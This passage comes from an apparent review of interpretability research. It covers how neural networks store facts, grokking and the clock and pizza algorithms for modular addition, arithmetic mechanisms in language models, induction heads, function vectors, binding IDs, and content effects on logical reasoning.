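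Overlap can also help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. This kind of overlap was more common when the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay. It poses a different problem for removing the training data, because the angles between features record which words appeared together. Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap helps less on data with different correlations.

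Storing features takes far fewer resources than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute whether both features in a pair are present. If only a few features are present at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store n such results grows like the logarithm of n. But a network design that can be set up to compute any ordered list of n results needs at least on the order of n log n bits of weights. A particular list might need fewer.

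It is less clear whether training leads networks to share neurons between operations in this way. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 simple functions, each of which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the advantage vanished when they removed an accidental mixing of inputs from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it computed only half the functions. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it approximated all 100. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. So even operations can share weights, but in this case the sharing depended on the loss function.

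### How much the weights can hold

Two groups have measured how much information fits into a transformer. Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These facts contain about 47 bits per person, so the researchers knew how much there was to learn. They wrote the facts into short biographies of up to 20 million people and trained models of many sizes on the text.

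The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per weight, 7 billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. After further training, the models could answer questions about the people in the biographies and compare their birthdays, as well as repeat the text.

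Other training data left less space for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless for the test, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the useless text. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage raised that to one-half.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no general rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorization by how many bits the model's predictions saved when encoding the sequences. The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about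 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, where general patterns do exist. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to save space by sharing information between them. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages they had never seen word for word about as often as passages from their training data. A correct continuation is therefore weak evidence that the passage itself is in the weights.

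A model can also learn a general rule when it has enough space to memorize its training examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to divide whole numbers in modular arithmetic, which wraps around at a prime number. Some of these models learned the rule without memorizing the examples first, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorize them. Song and Ye's explanation is that these models could learn the rule faster than they could memorize the examples. They timed how long models took to learn division and how long they took to fit random answers containing the same amount of information. According to the curve they fitted, memorizing took about 37 passes through the data when the data would fill a tenth of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 passes when it would fill half. Models began to memorize first at roughly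 the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule.

Their models held only about 0.785 bits per weight, well below the 2 to 4 that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives for language models. These figures evidently depend on the kind of information and the method of training, and they are totals for a whole network. In a model that can hold 25 million bits, no particular 704 bits belong to one sequence.

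### Recall without a lookup instruction

A standard transformer can look up a table entry, as capital(country) does, only in its first step, when it fetches the rows for each token and its position. A name such as Naypyidaw usually takes up several tokens and has no row of its own, and neither does "The capital of Myanmar is". After the first step, the network can only multiply, add and apply fixed functions such as softmax.

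A transformer therefore has to use computation to retrieve a stored fact. Attention layers combine the pieces of the name and the word "capital" until the vector at the current position points in a suitable direction. Feed-forward layers compare that vector with all their keys and add up the values. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the keys alone require 67 million multiplications for every token, even when no fact is needed. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that transformers have to "simulate retrieval through computation". Just recognizing a common multi-token name can occupy several early layers, so they built a network with a real lookup table.

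A network recalls a fact by computing how well the input matches stored keys. The match doesn't have to be exact, so different wordings of a question can lead to the same fact. But this also means that if an engineer edits one value to correct a country's capital, the output changes for every input that gives that value's key a positive score.

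## A rule and a lookup table inside one network

Some small networks first memorize their training examples and later replace that memory with a general rule. The best understood cases are transformers trained on modular arithmetic. For part of training, the same weights hold both the memorized answers and the rule, and researchers know the rule in enough detail to measure each separately.

### A rule that arrives late

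In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables, such as the one for division modulo 97, where only remainders after dividing by 97 count. They gave each number its own token with "no internal structure", so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half the division table and tested it on the other half.

Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the other half was no better than chance. That accuracy began to rise only after about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to approach 100%. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. It didn't happen for x³ + xy² + y, where the networks memorized up to 95% of the table without learning the pattern in the time allowed.

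### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It began to answer the others correctly after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

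The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the positions of a hand on a dial with 113 marks. At frequency k, the hand starts at mark 0 and moves k marks for each unit of the number a. It stops at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so every number has five angles.

The calculation has three steps at each frequency. First, the network looks up the row for each number in its embedding table, which supplies the cosine and sine of the number's angle. Next, it combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from trigonometry:

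cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when the angle of c matches the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 turns the hand 1,400 marks. That is 12 full turns and 44 marks. The number 50 leaves the hand at mark 22. The cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for the first angle, and 0.341 and 0.940 for the second. The identities give

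cos: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of mark 66. The number 37 also lies at mark 66, so its score is 1. But 45 lies at mark 65 and scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. The other frequencies separate the two answers:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
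| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the best wrong answers are 21 and 53, with totals of 2.59. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. When they deleted everything in the scores outside the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly harming the network's performance. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

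### Measuring the memory and the rule

Nanda and colleagues used the same formula to look for the rule in earlier versions of the network, which still relied on memorized answers. For any answer c, the network's scores on all 12,769 questions form a grid, and any such grid can be written as a sum of waves. The rule contributes only waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so their contribution spreads thinly over thousands of waves.

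Two measures are based on this difference. Restricted loss is the network's error with only the rule's key frequencies left in. Excluded loss is its error on the training questions with only those frequencies removed. If excluded loss is low, the network can answer the training questions from memory.

During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the training loss while restricted loss stayed high, because the network was memorizing. Over the next 8,000 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network's answers came to depend more on the rule and less on memory. Its performance on new questions hardly changed, presumably because the memorized part still added arbitrary scores that outweighed the rule's. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the error on new questions suddenly dropped, well after the network had built most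 of the rule.

These measures separate two parts of the network's output, but they do not assign each weight to one part or the other. They also depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified by studying the finished network. And they require a grid of all possible questions, which is easy to produce for addition modulo 113 and impossible for ordinary text.

### Why training discards the memory

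The memorized answers were already correct on the training questions, so it is not obvious why further training would remove them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace this to weight decay. With weight decay, the quantity that training reduces is

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is correct, larger scores still reduce the prediction loss by making the network more confident. But larger scores usually need larger weights, which increase the penalty.

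Suppose a network contains two circuits, or sets of parts, and each produces the right answers on the training data. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to develop more slowly. When both circuits developed at the same speed in a simple simulation, the delay before generalization disappeared.

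A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store every new example, while a rule handles new examples without any change. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on so many correct examples that they relied almost entirely on the rule. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce scores of the same size when they had more examples. The size of the training set made no difference to how large the weights had to be in the networks that used the rule.

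The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of examples, with the memory more efficient below it. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction by taking networks that had learned the rule from the full table and training them further on a small part of it. When that part had fewer examples than the critical number, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on other questions fell to nearly zero. The researchers called this ungrokking. The drop came at the same training set size whatever the strength of the weight decay. So a rule already in the weights can still depend on the data used in later training, even when nothing in that data contradicts the rule.

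They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with a mixture of the two circuits and intermediate accuracy, such as 83%.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run on division. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the size of the starting weights controls whether grokking occurs.

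More recent work supports the link between grokking and the size of the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked. For multiplication modulo 53, a measure of the total size of the weights fell from 10,431 during memorization to 257 afterwards. The paper's theory also predicts no grokking when the two solutions need weights of similar size, and networks did not grok on sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few chosen digits contain an odd number of 1s.

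### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to a transformer could lead it to learn a different algorithm. They called the method Nanda and colleagues described the clock, because it adds angles. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which they thought the attention layer made possible. They therefore trained a second transformer with fixed, equal attention shares on addition modulo 59.

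This network also placed numbers on circles, but it used the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both equal 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the center to 3. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies on the same line, on the other side of the center, and 8 + 10 is also 6 on a clock. Each answer thus has its own line through the center, and the area around that line forms two opposite slices, as on a pizza. To find the slice, the network needs only something like an absolute value, which a feed-forward layer can compute easily. The score for an answer c is

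|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When they are exactly opposite, as in 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 on a clock, the midpoint is always the center, so it gives no information about the answer. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers nearly opposite on one are closer on another. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

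Two similar networks had apparently learned different algorithms from the same data, so there seemed to be no single algorithm to extract for the task. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two algorithms were different. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and examined the inputs to the feed-forward layer, one frequency at a time. In both networks, the inputs formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of their variation in two dimensions. Adding the two positions on the circle produces this shape. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

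The identities still describe what the network eventually computes, but the multiplication happens differently. A typical neuron in the feed-forward layer receives a sum of two waves, and

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero. This distorts the wave in (a + b)/2 and creates a component with twice the frequency, which is a wave in a + b. The attention layer therefore doesn't have to supply the neurons with a product. The two networks still differed in their outputs, since the scores of the supposed clock depended much less on a − b.

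*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the known solutions have in common. It compares this shared method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so a network uses rough groups instead of exact remainders. At frequency 14, the group around 37 includes 29 and 45, since steps of 8 move the hand by only one mark. At frequency 35, the nearest neighbors of 37 are 79 and 108. Each frequency gives a different group of plausible answers, with the correct answer at the center of every group. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to stand out clearly grows only like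 the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

It is less clear why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier theories analyzed the weights as waves from the start, which assumes part of the answer. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the choice of frequencies as a lottery among candidates.

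### What was separated

The written formula is largely independent of the network's training data. It contains none of the 3,800 training questions, and anyone can apply it to another modulus by replacing 113. Only the list of frequencies is arbitrary, and networks with different random starting weights may use different frequencies.

Inside the network, the rule is less general because it works only on numbers that have a row in the embedding table. The network cannot add 5 to 200, because it has no token for 200 and no method for building larger numbers from digits. The 113 rows are also content in the sense used here, since each stores one symbol's positions on the circles.

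An observation by Power and colleagues shows that the symbols are interchangeable. A network that adds modulo 4 can also multiply modulo 5 if someone relabels its symbols. The powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the symbols for 0, 1, 2 and 3 can stand for these numbers in that order. To multiply 4 by 3, the network adds 2 and 3. The result is 1 modulo 4, and the symbol for 1 now stands for 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. In the same way, one network could both add modulo 96 and multiply nonzero numbers modulo 97. The relabeling changes what the rows mean without changing the layers that combine them.

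The operation can also be independent of how the numbers reach it. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer that adds both plain numbers and numbers it fetches from variables. The same circuit does the addition in both cases, while a separate attention mechanism finds the values.

These findings are about networks that have finished grokking. Training had already removed most of the memorized answers from their weights, so researchers did not have to.

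### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Studies of how they add give three main accounts that at first seem contradictory.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each apply to only some questions. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. To find the parts that matter, they copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the answer. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the circuit made of these parts reproduced 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later feed-forward layers were enough.

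Nikankin and colleagues then examined which questions activated each neuron. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it would raise the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such type. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the questions it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other questions. Each answer depends on several types, so removing one type rarely eliminates the correct answer.

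Unlike grokking, this mechanism developed gradually. In Pythia, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and further training slowly refined them. However, the researchers chose the categories, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern to count as a match.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports something closer to a single algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They modeled the activation for a number as a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. For 27 + 35, the circle of period 10 can give the last digit, 2. The circle of period 100 gives 62, and the line distinguishes 62 from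 162.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced the activation for a number with its position on the fitted helix. This restored most of the effect of the real activation (7.21 out of 8.34 on their scale), while a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions restored 6.13. By their account, attention heads bring the two helices together, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that builds the new helix. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama, and the helix for a single number did worse than the general summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

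*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how features in a model affect one another. The graphs showed two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimated the sum, while the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. The last-digit path resembles a memorized table of single-digit sums, and it works for any pair of numbers with those endings.

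These findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. The rough-size path has the same function as the line and the longest-period circle in the helix, and the last-digit path has the same function as the circle of period 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, with slow waves for the approximate size and fast waves for properties such as whether the answer is even. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to even numbers as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would classify it as part of a wave of period 2. The network that adds modulo 113 would also look like a bag of heuristics to someone who listed its neurons one by one, since each responds to certain bands of numbers.

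Researchers still disagree about how systematic the collection is. In the modular network, one formula describes most of the neurons, and together they answer every question correctly. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons in language models often fail to respond to some of the questions that fit their pattern, and they think waves are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance of the real neuron inputs. Both results are compatible with an approximate rule that has many local exceptions. Merullo and colleagues found that removing the low-curvature parts of a model's weights reduces its recitation of memorized text but also damages arithmetic, so the two may be hard to separate.

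At least part of the mechanism also serves other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers using waves, and finds that the model uses the same base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months. But the researchers had to amplify their changes to these features tenfold to control the model's answers, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

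Like the network that adds modulo 113, these models have a separate row for each number used in the experiments. Llama 3.1 has one for every number from 0 to 999. Models that split numbers into digits need further steps to combine the digits, and might add in another way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how numbers were split into tokens determined whether waves appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) affected which representation the model learned.

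## Operations that work on any content

The network that adds modulo 113 works only on its own 113 symbols, but language models contain operations that work on a much wider range of content. They can copy a word, match a name to a place or complete a pattern, and each operation uses the same mechanism for almost any word, name or pattern in the prompt. Researchers have tested this by filling prompts with arbitrary items and by moving parts of activations from one prompt to another.

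### Induction heads

Suppose a prompt consists of five unrelated tokens, "grape seven lamp of grape". A language model will tend to predict "seven" next, because "seven" followed "grape" the last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this behavior to two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token. The vector for "seven" then also records that "grape" came just before it.
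2. At the final "grape", the second head's query matches keys that record "grape" as the previous token. The best match is at the position of "seven".
3. The second head copies the value from that position, which raises the score for "seven".

Olsson and colleagues call the second head an induction head. They identify such heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Nothing in the training data indicates what comes next in a random sequence, so a head that predicts the repeat can't be relying on a memorized phrase. They write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are".

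The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared early and quite suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, switching these heads off greatly reduced that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence from newer models. With every induction head switched off, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

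In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined the weights themselves, using a minimal copying task and a modified transformer. They proved that training keeps the weights within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. At least in this small case, the operation can be described briefly in terms of the weights.

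### Function vectors

A prompt can also teach a model a task by example, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a few attention heads carry a summary of the task to the end of the prompt, and that inserting this summary into a different prompt can make the model do the same task there.

For each task, the researchers recorded the average output of every attention head on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. The heads that did most to restore the right answer carried the task. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, they selected ten heads and added up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for that task, and they used it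 by adding it to an activation about a third of the way through the network.

The six main tasks were to give a word's opposite, its French translation, its plural, its past tense, its capitalized form, or the capital of a country. Without any examples, GPT-J gave the desired answer 5.5% of the time, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 other tasks, the two models scored 46.1% and 74.2% with function vectors. All these tests included only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. In one sentence that would normally end with a word's meaning, GPT-J gave the opposite 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

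A function vector is more like the name of a function than its code. Adding it in late layers has little effect, which suggests that the layers after the usual insertion point compute the function. The model still has to get each country's capital from its weights, as in the earlier experiment with Poland and Warsaw.

### Binding names to attributes

Consider a prompt that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the activations:

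```
Alice  + tag 1        France   + tag 1
Bob    + tag 2        Thailand + tag 2
```

When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second, which should swap the tags without changing the countries.

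LLaMA-30B originally answered 99% of questions correctly about the first person and 100% about the second. After the exchange, it matched each person with the other's country, so its accuracy fell to 0% and 3%. Exchanging the tags on the names instead had the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of tags, the pairs matched again and accuracy rose to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

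The tags also work for other kinds of content. In a version with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about who likes which fruit and 71% with tags from a task about colored shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own tags. Guessing would give 33%.

There is at least one exception. In a multiple-choice task, a related model called Tulu-13B stored each option's letter together with its text, so changing a tag could not exchange the two. Later work has refined the account. According to *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), binding depends on a small set of directions that record the order in which a prompt mentions things. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds that models collect information about all the members of a group at the last one.

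### Variables and patterns

Programs use variables to apply one operation to many values. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to follow chains of variables in 17-line programs. A shortened program might read:

```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w, so the network has to follow the chain from w to j to k and answer 2. The chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains. After training, the network answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

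Wu and colleagues found that the network represents variable names and values in different directions of its activations. Replacing only the value part with the one from another program changed the answer as expected 92% of the time. Replacing only the name part did so 87% of the time. One attention head handled both the second and third steps of a chain, so the network had not learned an entirely separate mechanism for each step.

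The network also kept a shortcut from an earlier stage of training, when it mostly answered with a number from one of the first two lines. This was enough for 56% accuracy because the longer chains tended to start there. The finished network still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line, and the general mechanism overrides it when the answer is elsewhere. A shortcut that works only on the training distribution can therefore remain alongside a general operation without lowering accuracy. In the networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, training removed most of the earlier solution.

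Every letter and digit in these programs also appeared in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of content by drawing random English tokens from the vocabulary of Llama3-70B. Each prompt showed two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the start of a third. In an ABA prompt, for instance, the model should follow "lamp seven lamp", "fox rain fox" and "of grape" with "of". The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

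Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that together continue a pattern of As and Bs. Heads in early layers mark each token as an A or a B, depending on which tokens in the example match. Heads in middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in late layers then fetch the token marked with that letter.

To check that the early heads represent roles, the researchers compared prompts containing examples like "lamp seven lamp" and "seven lamp lamp". Both end in the same token, but "lamp" is the A in the first and the B in the second. Copying the heads' outputs from one prompt to the other pushed the model toward the answer for the source prompt's pattern. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers,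 they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result.

The middle-layer heads were mostly the same ones that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82), and overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (0.13). Completing a pattern of roles therefore seems to be a different operation from copying a particular token. But the outputs of the early and middle heads also contained some information about the specific tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be one reason the subject of an argument affects how well models reason about it.

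### How training data make an operation general

Training data can determine whether a network learns this kind of operation. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped the average activations for roles A and B and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other pattern's answer.

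In one experiment, Li and Webb allowed some tokens to appear only as A during training and others only as B. Without this restriction, the answer switched 98% of the time. When the restriction applied to every token, the answer almost never switched, even though the network still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly. Reversing the restricted roles in the test also made networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens fail, but not those with larger vocabularies.

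High accuracy on familiar kinds of input is therefore weak evidence that an operation is independent of content. More varied training data made such independence more likely. With two patterns and no restricted tokens, the exchange almost never worked in networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, and almost always worked in those with 500 or more. Even the small-vocabulary networks developed the general mechanism when training continued long after they had learned the task. Network design mattered much less, since a plain feed-forward network without attention also passed the test.

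### When beliefs affect logic

In logic, the validity of an argument depends only on its form. The following argument is invalid, because the readers who are professors might not be students:

- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
- Therefore some students are professors.

Given two arguments of the same form, people are more likely to accept the one whose conclusion is easier to believe, such as "some students write essays". Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. The people and all five models judged such arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their most common mistake was to call an invalid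 argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

The effect depended on the task. Accuracy did not differ significantly on simple comparisons, such as inferring from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller. In a harder task, the models had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Several models, like people, did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it linked unrelated properties of words.

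*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms. The model was given arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and tested on whether it scored C higher than B. Some heads raise the score for B, because B followed the words "All A are" in the first premise. Induction heads do the same kind of copying, which gives the wrong answer here. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 lowers the score for B. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt.

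When Kim and colleagues kept these heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model's performance on letters recovered completely. The model also needed these heads for arguments with real words. The heads were enough to restore most of its performance when the premises were true, such as "All men are humans", but not when the premises were false, such as "All people are blond". The researchers also changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. Changing a letter had almost no average effect on the gap between those terms' scores, but changing a word reduced the gap by an average of 0.66, with wide variation. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads bring in knowledge about the world.

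The mechanism works on any letters but only for some forms of argument, so it is not a general rule of logic. It lowers the score of a repeated term, which gives the right answer here without using the meaning of "all". Of 15 valid forms of argument, GPT-2 Medium reached 60% accuracy on only four. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four, but accuracy on one of the others was 4%.

Newer small models did better. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights scored 100% with letters, 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 100%, 81% and 70%. But some older Pythia models did slightly better with false premises than with true ones.

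### Attempts to reduce the effect

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that changing activations while the model runs reduces content effects and improves accuracy. However, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. The problem extends beyond syllogisms, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites similar effects for various rules of propositional logic.

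In 2026, a public competition called SemEval included a task on separating content from formal reasoning. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 arguments, which were evenly divided between the combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The scoring formula was

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If accuracy and the content effect are both expressed as percentages, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect but 45 with an effect of two points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) objects that this scoring can severely penalize good systems when the sample is small.

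That team found a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model, working alone, so it used the model to translate arguments into formulas and left the reasoning to a conventional logic program. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly reduces arguments to their logical structure, and notes that the problem has no simple, effective solution yet. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) instead trained small models partly on logical notation. This lowered the bias, but the best model scored only 27.80%. The translation methods remove the content before the logical step, which avoids the entanglement but leaves it in the model's weights.

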